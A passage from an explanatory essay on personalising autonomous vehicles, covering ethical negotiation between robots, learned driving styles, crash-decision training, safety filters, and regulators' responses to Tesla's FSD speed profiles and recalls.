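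The robots never exchange grades, and each compares an offer only with its own user's grades. Doubling all of Alice's grades would therefore not change the outcome, and the software doesn't need to measure whether she feels more strongly than Bob. But adding up grades is a moral choice that Alice didn't make. An elderly traveller with a pet would score 4 and go ahead of an injured traveller with 3, although Alice ranks injury above either old age or having a pet alone.

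### Ten invented users

Memon and colleagues tested the software on two TurtleBot 4s, small wheeled research robots. They invented ten users, with 17 dispositions and 27 possible conditions, and had every pair negotiate four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital one. Each pair got the same result in all four runs of a scenario. Of the 45 pairs, 35 reached agreement in the airport (77.8 percent) and 33 in the hospital (73.3 percent). For 16 pairs, the result differed between the two scenarios.

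Alice and Bob, one of these pairs, show how close the scores can be. In the trials, Alice is also pregnant, while Bob has health problems and is not a native speaker. The totals below come from matching each of their conditions to the closest graded disposition, and they agree with the reported outcomes.

| Context | Whose grades | Total for Alice's conditions | Total for Bob's conditions | Gives way? |
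|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Alice's | 13 | 10 | no |
| Airport | Bob's | 9 | 14 | no |
| Hospital | Alice's | 17 | 16 | no |
| Hospital | Bob's | 14 | 13 | yes |

Neither Alice nor Bob gives way at the airport, but Bob gives way in the hospital by a single point. The robots disclose one condition per round to protect their users' privacy. Because the margin is so small, Alice's robot has to disclose all five of her conditions, including her pregnancy and emotional distress, for her to go first down a corridor.

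Every outcome matched the researchers' expectations, but they had derived those expectations from the same invented profiles. The match therefore shows that the software applies its rule correctly. No real user has yet judged whether the results are fair. The agreement rate also depends on the invented profiles. Memon and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of grades lowered the rate by keeping the totals close together.

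When negotiation fails, the robots use a built-in rule such as first come, first served. The loser waits, finds another lift or changes its route. Failure therefore has only minor consequences in a corridor or a car park, and the same would be true on the road as long as both cars could safely stop.

### What a car can settle in 0.67 seconds

The negotiations took between 0.40 and 1.07 seconds, with an average of 0.67. To see how the time grows, Memon and colleagues generated random users with far longer profiles. With 25 active conditions per user, the robots needed 2.7 to 3.0 seconds, whether the profile contained 25, 50 or 100 dispositions, and with 100 active conditions they needed 11.5 seconds. The delay comes mainly from exchanging messages, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Running the software on a separate computer cut the delay by about half. The ten invented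 users had at most eight active conditions each, which is probably more realistic than 25 or 100.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 9 metres during a negotiation that takes 0.67 seconds, and 15 metres during one that takes 1.07 seconds. This is fast enough to decide who gets a parking space or a charging point, or who reverses in a narrow street. It is also fast enough for many merges, since a car whose lane ends in 150 metres has about 11 seconds at 50 km/h. It is too slow for a crash dilemma, because the car would use up nearly two thirds of its stopping distance while it negotiated.

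The robots also had a stable local network, where a message and its reply took 2.8 milliseconds on average. Two moving cars might lose their connection during a negotiation, so each would need a safe fallback, such as slowing down as if it had to give way. Memon and colleagues suggest adding a deadline. As the deadline approached, a robot could disclose everything at once, settle for a lower utility or give up.

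Traffic law narrows the range of decisions further. If the law gives one car priority, the other can't gain it with a better score. At most, the car with priority could let the other go first, as a courteous driver might.

### False claims and generous users

RobEthiChor doesn't check what users say about themselves, so anyone who wants a parking space near the hospital entrance has an incentive to claim an emergency. The service-robot framework by Reichert and colleagues verifies some emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass, and infers others from sensor data. They leave deliberate deception to future work and suggest assigning probabilities to unverifiable claims.

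In a simple version, the robot would multiply each grade by the probability *p* that the claim is true. Alice's robot would then accept Bob's last offer if 2 + 5*p* > 3, that is, if *p* is above 0.2. If fewer than one in five travellers who claimed an emergency really had one, Bob would lose the lift because of other people's lies. Requiring proof would protect him, but a hospital letter would reveal more private information to a stranger's car than the decision requires. A certificate that confirmed an urgent need without naming it would be better.

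Healthy people do badly even if nobody lies. If Maria has no listed condition, her total is zero, and her car gives way to anyone with a condition that she grades above zero, including a pet. On a busy morning she could circle the car park for an hour. RobEthiChor's formula does not include how often she has already given way. In Chen and colleagues' model of cure allocation, helping a group stops adding value after a certain point. This suggests that Maria's car could count her recent concessions and require a stronger claim for each further one.

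A selfish user can exploit the system by giving a 5 to the conditions they usually have and a 1 to everything else. They will rarely give way but still benefit when others do. Selfish crash settings create the same collective problem, although here the worst result is usually that everyone goes back to first come, first served.

Two generous users create a different problem. Suppose Alice gives elderly people a 5 and injured people a 2, and Bob does the reverse. Whichever robot makes the first offer wins because the other accepts at once, so the winner is arbitrary. In the trials, the starting roles never affected the outcome, so this problem apparently didn't arise among the ten invented users.

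### Three cars at a junction

RobEthiChor handles only two parties at a time. Reichert and colleagues suggest dealing with larger groups through several two-party negotiations and a policy for combining the results. But the results may be impossible to combine into an order. Suppose three cars arrive together at a junction where no rule gives any of them priority:

| Passenger | Grade for injured people | Grade for elderly people | Grade for people with a child |
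|---|---|---|---|
| Injured | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Elderly | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| With a child | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The injured passenger gives way to the elderly passenger, who gives way to the passenger with a child, who gives way to the injured passenger. Each pair agrees on who should go first, but the three agreements form a cycle, so nobody can go first. Voting theorists have long known about such cycles. A fixed rule, such as letting the car that has waited longest go, would break this one.

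### Several people in one car

Reichert and colleagues' framework comes closest to handling several occupants, because one robot represents several users and negotiates internally by alternating between their viewpoints. In their shopping-centre example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Using Alice's grades, her conditions total 7 (4 + 3) and Bob's total 2. Using Bob's grades, hers total 8 (5 + 3) and his total 4. Alice scores higher in both cases, so the robot stays with her. In simulation, the framework gave the expected result in all 90 tests with ten invented users. The speed tests took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, including about one second to load the second user's data.

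This method decides whose request comes first, such as when two passengers in a shared taxi want different stops. It doesn't help when they disagree about how the taxi should treat someone else. If Maria would let another car merge and her fellow passenger wouldn't, their ages and injuries are irrelevant, and the taxi has to make one choice for both of them.

Averaging the two passengers' weights, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system, seems acceptable when the only downside is a delay of a few seconds. It is harder to defend when Maria's generosity towards a cyclist would put her fellow passenger in more danger. In that case, the taxi should probably use a standard setting unless both passengers have agreed to something else.

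### People outside without a profile

Pedestrians, cyclists and people driving ordinary cars can't send offers. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open problem how to represent affected people who can't or don't take part. They argue that a negotiation can be unfair because of who takes part and what participants must disclose, as well as its result.

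Maria's car could make an offer on a pedestrian's behalf, using conditions that its cameras can detect, such as a wheelchair. But the car would score that offer by Maria's grades, and the pedestrian couldn't reject the outcome. The car also couldn't consider a heart condition or a funeral the pedestrian has to get to, because cameras can't detect them. The Ethical Valence Theory of Evans and colleagues avoids part of this problem by giving people outside the car a claim whether or not they have a profile or a phone. So negotiation seems best suited to matters of convenience between people who can both take part, with physical safety settled beforehand.

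An agreement between two cars can burden others even when it only concerns convenience. If Maria's car stops to let another car out of a side street, the cyclist behind her has to brake. Her car should therefore check how each agreement would affect everyone nearby before acting on it.

### A profile on a phone

Profiles are harder to use in cars that people share. *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, an essay from the Exosoul project, imagines two rented cars competing for a parking space at a shopping mall. By default, the closer car would take it, but the passenger in the other car has chosen to disclose that they are in poor health. The closer car gives way because its passenger is generous towards people in poor health. The essay compares this disclosure to a "baby on board" sign. It leaves open how passengers would load their preferences into a car they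 had never used.

In the blog post *The Argument For a Moral Machine in Autonomous Driving*, Riehle suggests that passengers store their moral values on a phone and place it on a reader when they get into an autonomous taxi. He had earlier proposed a similar system for private cars, but the companies he approached turned it down, arguing that nobody would buy a car that asked whether they valued their own life above a grandmother's.

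Riehle expects taxis to change this. A taxi company has a contract with its passengers but not with pedestrians, so it could limit its liability for a passenger's death by contract, which would give it a financial reason to sacrifice the passenger. Passengers would respond by demanding control over the decision. The argument depends on courts upholding such a contract, which is doubtful where consumer law forbids companies to exclude liability for death. It also leaves out that a taxi company known for sacrificing its passengers would soon lose customers.

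A portable profile also needs a common vocabulary. RobEthiChor's users can reuse their profiles only in systems built on the same architecture, and a taxi can't use grades for an airport lift to decide how much room to leave a cyclist. Manufacturers would have to agree on a list of conditions and dispositions, and whoever wrote that list would determine which preferences passengers could express.

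They would also have to decide how long the taxi keeps the data. Memon and colleagues' robots delete passengers' information when the mission ends, which protects privacy. But Autili and colleagues want systems to record the preferences and circumstances behind each decision, so that others can audit it. If Maria's taxi gave way to another car and a cyclist was hurt as a result, investigators would need the offers that the taxi had deleted. Records that only investigators could open, and that were deleted after a few months, might protect privacy while still allowing audits.

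Martin Stein, a reader of Riehle's post, suggested leaving the moral system out of the profile. Passengers would press a pedal to make the car drive more aggressively, and the pedal could later become a slider and then a profile setting. This setting would be much easier to carry from one taxi to the next than a list of graded dispositions, and the car could learn it from ordinary driving.

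## Drive My Way and driving that adapts to one person

Cars on sale offer a few preset driving modes. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to imitate one driver's habits from their ordinary driving and also responds to requests such as "I'm late for work". It combines a lasting description of the person with a momentary wish, as a car with a moral profile would have to. But it learns driving style rather than moral preferences, and the researchers tested it only in CARLA, a driving simulator.

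### Thirty drivers and their embeddings

Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive twenty simulated scenarios, which involved overtaking, merging, crossing junctions and reacting to pedestrians. In one scenario they had to turn across a stream of cyclists, and in another a slow hazard such as a bicycle partly blocked the lane.

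From these data, the system learns a user embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to adapt to a person. One network turns the questionnaire into such a list, and another does the same with a short stretch of driving. Training makes the two lists similar when they belong to the same driver and dissimilar when they don't. For a stretch of driver *m*'s driving, it minimises

loss = −ln( e^(*s*ₘ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/τ) )

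Here *s*ⱼ is the similarity between the driving and driver *j*'s questionnaire, from −1 to 1, and τ is a constant. The fraction is the probability of matching the driving to the right questionnaire. Suppose there are three drivers and τ is 0.5. Maria's driving has a similarity of 0.8 to her own questionnaire and 0.3 and 0.1 to the other two, so the fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. If training changes the similarities to 0.9, 0.1 and −0.1, the fraction rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29.

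After training, the car computes the embedding from the questionnaire alone, so it can adapt to people whose driving it has never recorded. But two people with identical answers get the same embedding, however differently they drive. The training also rewards any information that distinguishes drivers, so the numbers in the embedding may reflect a habit of accelerating hard as easily as concern for cyclists. Maria couldn't check them, because no number has a meaning she could understand on its own.

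### How a request changes the driving

The system starts from SimLingo, an existing model that takes in camera images and text and plans a path and a speed. An added component makes a personal adjustment to both:

action = base action + personal adjustment

Wang and colleagues trained the adjustment by reinforcement learning. The model generates four responses to each situation, and those that score above the average of the four become more likely. They gave higher scores to actions closer to what the driver had done, so that the model would learn the driver's habits. They also gave the model the embedding of the least similar driver and rescaled the original driver's action to suit that person. The scaling formula seems to contain a misprint. If Maria usually accelerates twice as hard as the other driver, the formula doubles her acceleration instead of halving it.

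The requests were written sentences, and the researchers did not test speech. Each scenario had nine, covering a conservative, a neutral and an aggressive style at three levels of directness. To teach the model to follow them, the researchers used another score:

*R* = *w*ₛ × safety + *w*ₑ × efficiency + *w*꜀ × comfort

- Safety is 1 if the time to collision is at least some threshold, and 0 otherwise.
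- Efficiency is 1 at a preferred speed and falls as the car's speed moves away from it.
- Comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits, and 0 otherwise.

A language model, GPT-5, proposed the weights, the preferred speed and the thresholds for each request, and experts reviewed them. An aggressive request raises the preferred speed and the weight on efficiency, and lowers the safety threshold. If the car is 12 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.4 seconds. With a threshold of 3 seconds for a conservative request and 2 for an aggressive one, this approach would earn no safety reward in the first case and the full reward in the second, even though the cyclist is in equal danger in both.

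Drive My Way treats a momentary judgement as an instruction, not as noise or as evidence about the person. The car follows the request, but the person's embedding stays the same however often they repeat it.

### Results against the baselines

The researchers compared the system with SimLingo, a version of an earlier system called StyleDrive, and a variant of their own system with its three weights fixed. All four drove the routes of Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tests, and any collision ended the route.

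| System | Efficiency, aggressive request | Efficiency, conservative request | Difference | Driving score, aggressive | Driving score, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive My Way | 281.6 | 237.1 | 18.8% | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| Drive My Way, fixed weights | 253.1 | 246.8 | 2.6% | 82.2 | 81.5 |
| StyleDrive | 256.7 | 242.2 | 6.0% | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| SimLingo | 247.6 | 238.8 | 3.7% | 78.6 | 78.2 |

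Drive My Way responded most strongly to requests, but it completed fewer routes successfully when asked to drive aggressively (67.4 percent) than when asked to drive conservatively (71.6 percent). In the aggressive style, it also kept a shorter average distance to the vehicle ahead, 26 metres instead of 30, even though it was driving faster.

The driver's embedding still affected the car's speed when the car received a request. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive request raised the average speed from 8.1 to 9.6 metres per second with Driver 1's embedding, and from 4.6 to 5.0 with Driver 2's. Even with an aggressive request, the car drove more slowly for Driver 2 than it did for Driver 1 without one.

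To test the embedding, the researchers grouped drivers by their recorded driving and checked how often the car's driving fell into the right person's group. For ten drivers, the average was 85 percent. Two drivers whose data the researchers kept out of training each scored 83 percent. Ten evaluators also rated how closely the car's driving resembled each driver's own, and the averages for the four main drivers ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

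Matching a user's own driving style is a doubtful goal, however. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people prefer a car that drives much more defensively than they do. They choose the style they believe is their own, but they actually drive more aggressively. Maria might therefore find a car that copied her driving perfectly to be reckless.

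### Weights instead of an embedding

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) describes a more transparent design. The car, also simulated in CARLA, has four weights that sum to 1, for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. In each training episode, the software drew random weights and rewarded the car accordingly, so a single network learned to drive with any combination. The user can change the weights during a trip without retraining. The core reward for making progress, avoiding collisions and staying in lane does not depend on the weights.

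The weights clearly changed how the car drove. In a right turn at a T-junction, its sideways acceleration reached 4.2 metres per second squared with all the weight on aggressiveness, and only 0.9 with all of it on comfort. But the car drove poorly overall. In tests of ten trained networks in seven scenarios, with 540 combinations of weights per network, the best version completed 57 percent of the route on average, even though the researchers had left traffic lights out of the task.

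Wang and colleagues used this method as a baseline for imitating individual drivers. It put the four main drivers in the right group in 25 to 58 percent of tests, compared with 83 to 92 percent for Drive My Way. In the comparison, the method had only two numbers per driver, for speed and comfort, which may explain some of the gap. Although it imitated drivers less well, it would give Maria weights that she could read, correct and confirm.

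Surmann and colleagues set the weights by hand, but other researchers have tried to learn such numbers:

- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, reduce a user's style to one number, which they learn from comparisons between examples of driving.
- *User-Driven Adaptation* (2024) showed 20 people videos of routes and changed the weights for travel time, scenery and road surface after each complaint. Complaints fell from 20 on the first map to 11 on the second and 2 on the third.
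- *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) assumes that a passenger prefers whichever of two trips produced the better average mood, and updates lasting weights with the logistic formula. The passengers were simulated. A real one might be in a bad mood because of a phone call.

None of these weights represents the risk to other people. Even "aggressiveness" in Surmann and colleagues' car rewards hard acceleration and sharp turns but doesn't reward cutting in front of anyone. Their design could include a fifth weight for risk to people outside the car, and that weight would be a simple moral profile.

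### Guessing what the passenger wants

*Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Intent2Drive, a system that tries to infer a passenger's wishes without a clear request. A language model reads what the passenger has said, along with notes on their background, mood, posture and situation. It first infers the passenger's goal, urgency, condition, preference and risk tolerance, then uses these to derive a destination and a driving style (aggressive, standard or conservative).

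The data came from questionnaires and interviews with 226 adults, who described 1,120 trips. GPT-4o wrote an altered version of each description for training, and the test used 240 real descriptions. After training, the model chose the right driving style in 85.4 percent of cases, up from 60.8 percent. A version that chose the driving style without first inferring the passenger's inner state reached 81.3 percent.

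In one case, a mother with a one-month-old baby needs to reach a hospital urgently after a family accident, but asks for a gentle ride. The model infers high urgency but still chooses the conservative style, whereas a car that detected only her urgency would have chosen wrongly.

A real car would have much less information than the model was given. When the model had only the passenger's words, its average accuracy for destination and style was 51.3 percent. Notes on background, mood, behaviour and emergencies raised this to 59.0 percent, and a summary of the situation raised it to 83.3 percent. But such a summary can contain most of the answer. One summary included the passenger's severe motion sickness, nausea and dizziness. The model read all of this information from written records, not from a camera or microphone.

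Luo and colleagues also connected the model to a planner in nuPlan, another driving simulator. On one of two test sets, it scored 93.0 when other vehicles replayed recorded movements and 84.1 when they reacted to the car. A conventional rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1 in the same two conditions. These scores measure ordinary driving, and no passenger has yet judged whether the car did what they wanted.

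Intent2Drive infers the passenger's state anew on each trip, so it complements a lasting profile but can't replace one. Its three driving styles are also crude. Luo and colleagues point out that two people who both want an "aggressive" car may disagree about how closely it should follow other cars or when it should overtake.

### When style is a moral preference

Taking a bend gently on an empty road is purely a matter of comfort. Following another car closely also affects the people in it, so following distance has moral consequences whether or not the driver thinks about them. It expresses a moral preference only if the driver chooses it at least partly for those people's sake. A regulator can limit following distances without knowing drivers' motives, but software designed to apply Maria's values to new situations needs information about why she keeps her distance.

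Researchers measure following distance as a time gap, the number of seconds a car is behind the one in front. In a driving simulator, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) estimated gaps of 1.0 to 2.4 seconds for the middle 80 percent of drivers, with a median of 1.6. At the study's typical speed of 95 km/h, those gaps are 26 to 63 metres.

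Other papers interpret the time gap to the car ahead in opposite ways. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it to measure efficiency and favours gaps of around 1.3 seconds. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) explains larger gaps by sensitivity to risk. A shorter gap saves an individual driver little time, since someone who follows the same car at 1.0 instead of 2.4 seconds arrives 1.4 seconds earlier.

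A simple invented model shows why the gap doesn't reveal the motive. Suppose a driver chooses the gap *T* that minimises

*hT* + (*c* + *s* + *o*) / *T*

The best gap is the square root of (*c* + *s* + *o*) / *h*, where *c* is the driver's dislike of sudden braking, *s* is their concern for their own safety, *o* is their concern for others and *h* is their haste.

| Driver | Haste | Comfort | Own safety | Others' safety | Chosen gap |
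|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 seconds |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 seconds |
| Carla | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 seconds |

All three follow at the same distance, and observing them follow for more hours would not reveal a difference. They might well differ when passing a cyclist, because extra room there does little for the driver's comfort or safety. Ben would give the cyclist more room than Anna or Carla. Software that had learned only "keeps a generous distance" would treat all three as considerate.

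### What a close pass reveals

The way a driver passes a cyclist helps distinguish some of these motives but introduces others. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) measured 96 cars as they passed a bicycle on city streets. The average distance was 169 centimetres, and a third of the cars passed within five feet (152 centimetres). A driver who leaves 140 centimetres may be in a hurry, may have misjudged the car's width, or may be keeping clear of oncoming traffic.

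Staying behind a cyclist isn't always considerate either. *CARE Drive* (2026) counts the cyclist's discomfort at being followed as a reason to overtake. Some of the 18 experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed made the same point, and they cited safety as a reason both to follow the cyclist and to overtake. Saving time is another plausible motive for overtaking. In a simulation in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), the car reached its goal in 18 seconds if it overtook and 35 if it didn't.

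In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) inferred which priorities could explain a car's choice of path. They scored three ways of overtaking a cyclist, and the option of staying behind, from the viewpoints of a driver who wants to save time, a cyclist who wants space and a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane. With equal weights, the closest pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. But many other combinations of weights also favour the closest pass, so someone who sees the car choose it can infer only a range of priorities. Near the edge of that range, a tiny change in the weights leads to a different choice.

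More observations don't fully solve the problem, because behaviour depends on a person's abilities as well as their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't uniquely determine both what someone wants and how they pursue it, and that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to fix this. If Maria passes cyclists at 140 centimetres, she may want that distance and judge it correctly, or she may want 170 and overestimate the gap by 30. Both explanations predict every pass equally well.

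A system that equates speed with aggressiveness can misclassify a cautious driver. In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), the more cautious of two simulated drivers accelerated hard and passed the merge point first because this reduced the risk it perceived.

Outside information can settle some of these cases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a person's systematic errors can make their behaviour more informative about their goals if the software has a correct model of those errors. With a wrong model, the software may do better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting guess. A parking test could show whether Maria misjudges distances. The car could also show her a recording of one of her close passes and ask whether she wants it to leave the same amount of room. If she is shocked, her driving was a poor guide to her values.

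### Crash decisions from two people's feedback

*Drive My Way* and the related systems learn from ordinary trips, while *The Ethical Decision Head* applies human feedback to unavoidable crashes. The researchers coded each of 200 crash scenarios as a list of 40 numbers, in a format that suits the CARLA simulator, but did not run them there. In each scenario, the software could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right, and a rulebook defined the correct choice under utilitarian and Kantian ethics.

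The Kantian answer was always to stay on course. Software that ignored the scenario would get every answer right, so the researchers used this version only to check that the training worked.

For the utilitarian version, two people from a college population compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. A reward model learned from their choices with the same logistic formula that Kim and colleagues used for the Moral Machine. The trained software then chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5 percent of test scenarios, compared with 90.3 percent without human feedback and 50 percent for always swerving left.

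*The Ethical Decision Head* attributes the low score to the raters' preference for self-sacrifice and concludes that the software learned ethics as people practice it. This is hard to accept in full, because the software swerved right but never left. Nobody has a moral reason to prefer right to left, so at least part of the result looks like failed training. The paper also reports that the reward model overfitted to noise in the feedback.

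To become personal, the system would need a reward model that takes the user's weights *z* as an input:

P(A over B for this user) = σ(*R*(A, *z*) − *R*(B, *z*))

Here σ is the logistic function and *R* is the learned reward. The researchers would need many more raters to learn how people differ. They would also need a few dozen answers from each user, and a group norm to fill the gaps. They could train one network on many values of *z*, as Surmann and colleagues did with driving styles, so they wouldn't have to retrain it for each new user. They would also have to test it on the user's later answers, because checking it against a rulebook can't show whether it has learned that person's values. An embedding from Drive My Way couldn't replace those answers, since the way someone brakes and steers doesn't reveal whom they would spare.

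### Limits that no preference can change

*The Ethical Decision Head* includes what it calls hard safety constraints, but they are only one term in a sum:

total reward = 0.3 × safety reward + 0.7 × learned reward

If a dangerous action has a safety reward of −5 and the highest possible learned reward, 3, its weighted total is −1.5 + 2.1 = 0.6. The software could still choose it over a safe action that the raters liked less. The fixed core reward in Surmann and colleagues' car has a similar weakness, because it discourages collisions but did not prevent them all.

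A firmer method checks each action after the personalised software has chosen it. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a filter that leaves safe actions alone and changes unsafe ones just enough to keep the car away from the edge of the road. The researchers deliberately tested it with a badly trained driving program, whose average number of collisions ranged from 7 to 28.6 across four simulated scenarios. With the filter, the program had none. Protecting cyclists is harder than avoiding road edges because the filter has to predict where cyclists will go.

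For following distance, the limit can be very simple:

actual gap = the larger of the learned gap and the minimum gap

The difficulty is choosing the minimum gap. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021), which analyses a controller that keeps a car at a safe distance, uses 0.4 seconds because that was the shortest gap in its data on human driving. A minimum set this way lets a car follow as closely as the most reckless driver in the data. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* reports that Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9. Most drivers in the truck study could keep their own gap with a minimum of 0.9 seconds, but a minimum of 1.8 would give more than half of them the same gap, so the setting would be personal only for the more cautious drivers.

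The same approach would fix the weakest point of Drive My Way. A request could still change the preferred speed and the comfort limits, but the time to collision that counts as safe would have a fixed minimum. A filter would enforce that minimum on the road as well as in training. Maria could then tell her car that she is late without reducing the cyclist's protection below the minimum.

A filter checks one moment at a time, so it can't prevent a personalised car from driving at the permitted limit on every trip. If the minimum passing distance is 150 centimetres, a car with a selfish profile may pass every cyclist at exactly that distance, while one with a considerate profile leaves 200 whenever there is room. Each pass is permissible, so regulators would also need to check how much risk a personalised car imposes on others on average.

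## Tesla's speed profiles and the regulators' response

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. The driver can control how much the car hurries by picking a speed profile from a menu that ranges from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". These profiles are the closest that cars on the road come to letting users set the trade-off between haste and risk to other people. The car doesn't learn this preference, since the driver selects it directly, and Tesla describes the choice in terms of speed and lane changes without mentioning morals.

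### From a lane-change setting to five profiles

Tesla first offered a Mad Max mode in 2018, before FSD was available, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. It was then the most aggressive of three settings for how readily the car changed lanes to gain speed. In October 2021, Tesla gave the test version of FSD three profiles named Chill, Average and Assertive, which also changed following distance and acceleration, according to Not a Tesla App.

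The current menu dates from October 2025, when Tesla added Sloth and revived Mad Max. The table combines information from the US owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, and the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*.

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | under the speed limit | more cautious choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | that of the slower lanes | as few changes as possible |
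| Standard | normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | not specified |
| Hurry | faster | more frequent changes |
| Mad Max | faster than Hurry | more frequent changes than Hurry |

Neither document gives a number for any profile. The car also takes into account the posted limit, the speed of other vehicles, navigation data and past data from other Teslas. Before the October 2025 update, drivers could use a scroll wheel to set exactly how far above the limit the car could go. The wheel now only switches between profiles.

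The options differ between countries. Tesla's manuals for the United States and Mexico list all five profiles. In Australia, The Driven's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) v14 review* found all but Mad Max in June 2026. European cars instead have a setting for the percentage by which they may exceed the speed limit.

In the US version, the car keeps the chosen profile for the next drive and stores it with the driver's other settings. The profile is therefore a lasting description of one person, but it is a poor guide to that person's values, for the same reason that following distance is. The Driven's reviewer switched from Standard to Sloth because an angry driver was tailgating him, and he enjoyed the other man's fury, so software that treated his choice as a sign of consideration for others would have been wrong.

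### The rolling-stop recall

At an American all-way stop, every driver must halt before entering the junction. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, describes a function that let cars roll through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It worked only if seven conditions held:

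1. The profile settings enabled it.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

The recall report doesn't name the profiles concerned. The Drive identifies them as Average and Assertive, based on the descriptions the car displayed, and InsideEVs had named the same two when the profiles came out. A Reuters story in Claims Journal (2022) mentions only Assertive. If The Drive and InsideEVs are right, an owner who picked Average, the middle option, for its following distance also got an illegal manoeuvre.

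Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then recalled 53,822 cars, disabling the function through a software update. It knew of no collision, injury or death linked to rolling stops. The driver had chosen the profile and was supervising, the car was moving at a jogging pace, and the junction appeared clear on its cameras. Tesla's report still lists the function as a defect that may increase the risk of collision. This is reasonable, because a full stop also protects a cyclist whom the cameras have missed, which the fifth condition does not.

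Speeding can also count as a defect in driving software. In February 2023, after pressure from regulators, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD, partly because the software didn't always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

The recalls matter for any car that learns from its owner. Suppose Maria habitually rolls through stop signs and her car copies her. The manufacturer would be in the same position as Tesla in 2022, but with a weaker excuse, because Maria never asked the car to do it. In an ordinary car, the driver has to break the rule each time, whereas with a profile the driver decides once and the software repeats the violation on every trip. The same happens in every car whose owner made that choice.

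### Mad Max and the wider investigation

Soon after Mad Max returned in October 2025, drivers reported on social media that cars using it exceeded speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for information. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla did not immediately comment but reposted a description of Mad Max as the mode for people running late. NHTSA does not appear to have published any outcome of its request.

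Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a much larger investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car entered a junction against a red light and then crashed. The investigation was not about the speed profiles, so its figures don't measure how dangerous Mad Max is.

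Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that complaints in that investigation had risen to 62 by December 2025. NHTSA later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions and does not seem to have announced a conclusion since.

### Responsibility with a supervising driver

In its statement about Mad Max, NHTSA added that the person at the wheel is "fully responsible" for how the car drives and for obeying traffic law. Tesla takes the same position and writes in the Model S owner's manual, "You are driving Model S at all times."

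For speed, this is a reasonable demand on the driver. If Maria selects Mad Max, she can see how fast she is going and can brake at any time. The demand is harder to meet when the car makes a sudden mistake. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, points out that a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first put them back on it, while the wheel may be turning on its own.

Yet calling the driver "fully responsible" can't rule out the manufacturer's responsibility. NHTSA opened its wider investigation after finding that FSD had "induced" behaviour that broke traffic laws, and both recalls concerned cars with a supervising driver. A driver's duty to obey the speed limit is separate from a manufacturer's duty to sell cars without safety defects, and a single trip can violate both. The statement means that Maria can't blame the car when the police stop her, but it doesn't allow Tesla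 to sell any setting a customer is willing to choose.

The change to the scroll wheel also makes Maria's choice less informed. A driver who set an offset of 10 mph knew roughly how much speeding to expect. When Maria chooses Mad Max, the software sets the speed based on traffic and other inputs, and she finds out how far above the limit it goes only by watching the speedometer. That doesn't excuse her for letting it continue, but moral responsibility for a setting depends partly on understanding it, and Tesla could easily publish the numbers.

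### Responsibility in a driverless taxi

Tesla also runs taxis that drive without a supervising person. Some are Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel. NHTSA's sentence can't apply to a human behind the wheel in these cars, and a passenger can't be responsible for braking.

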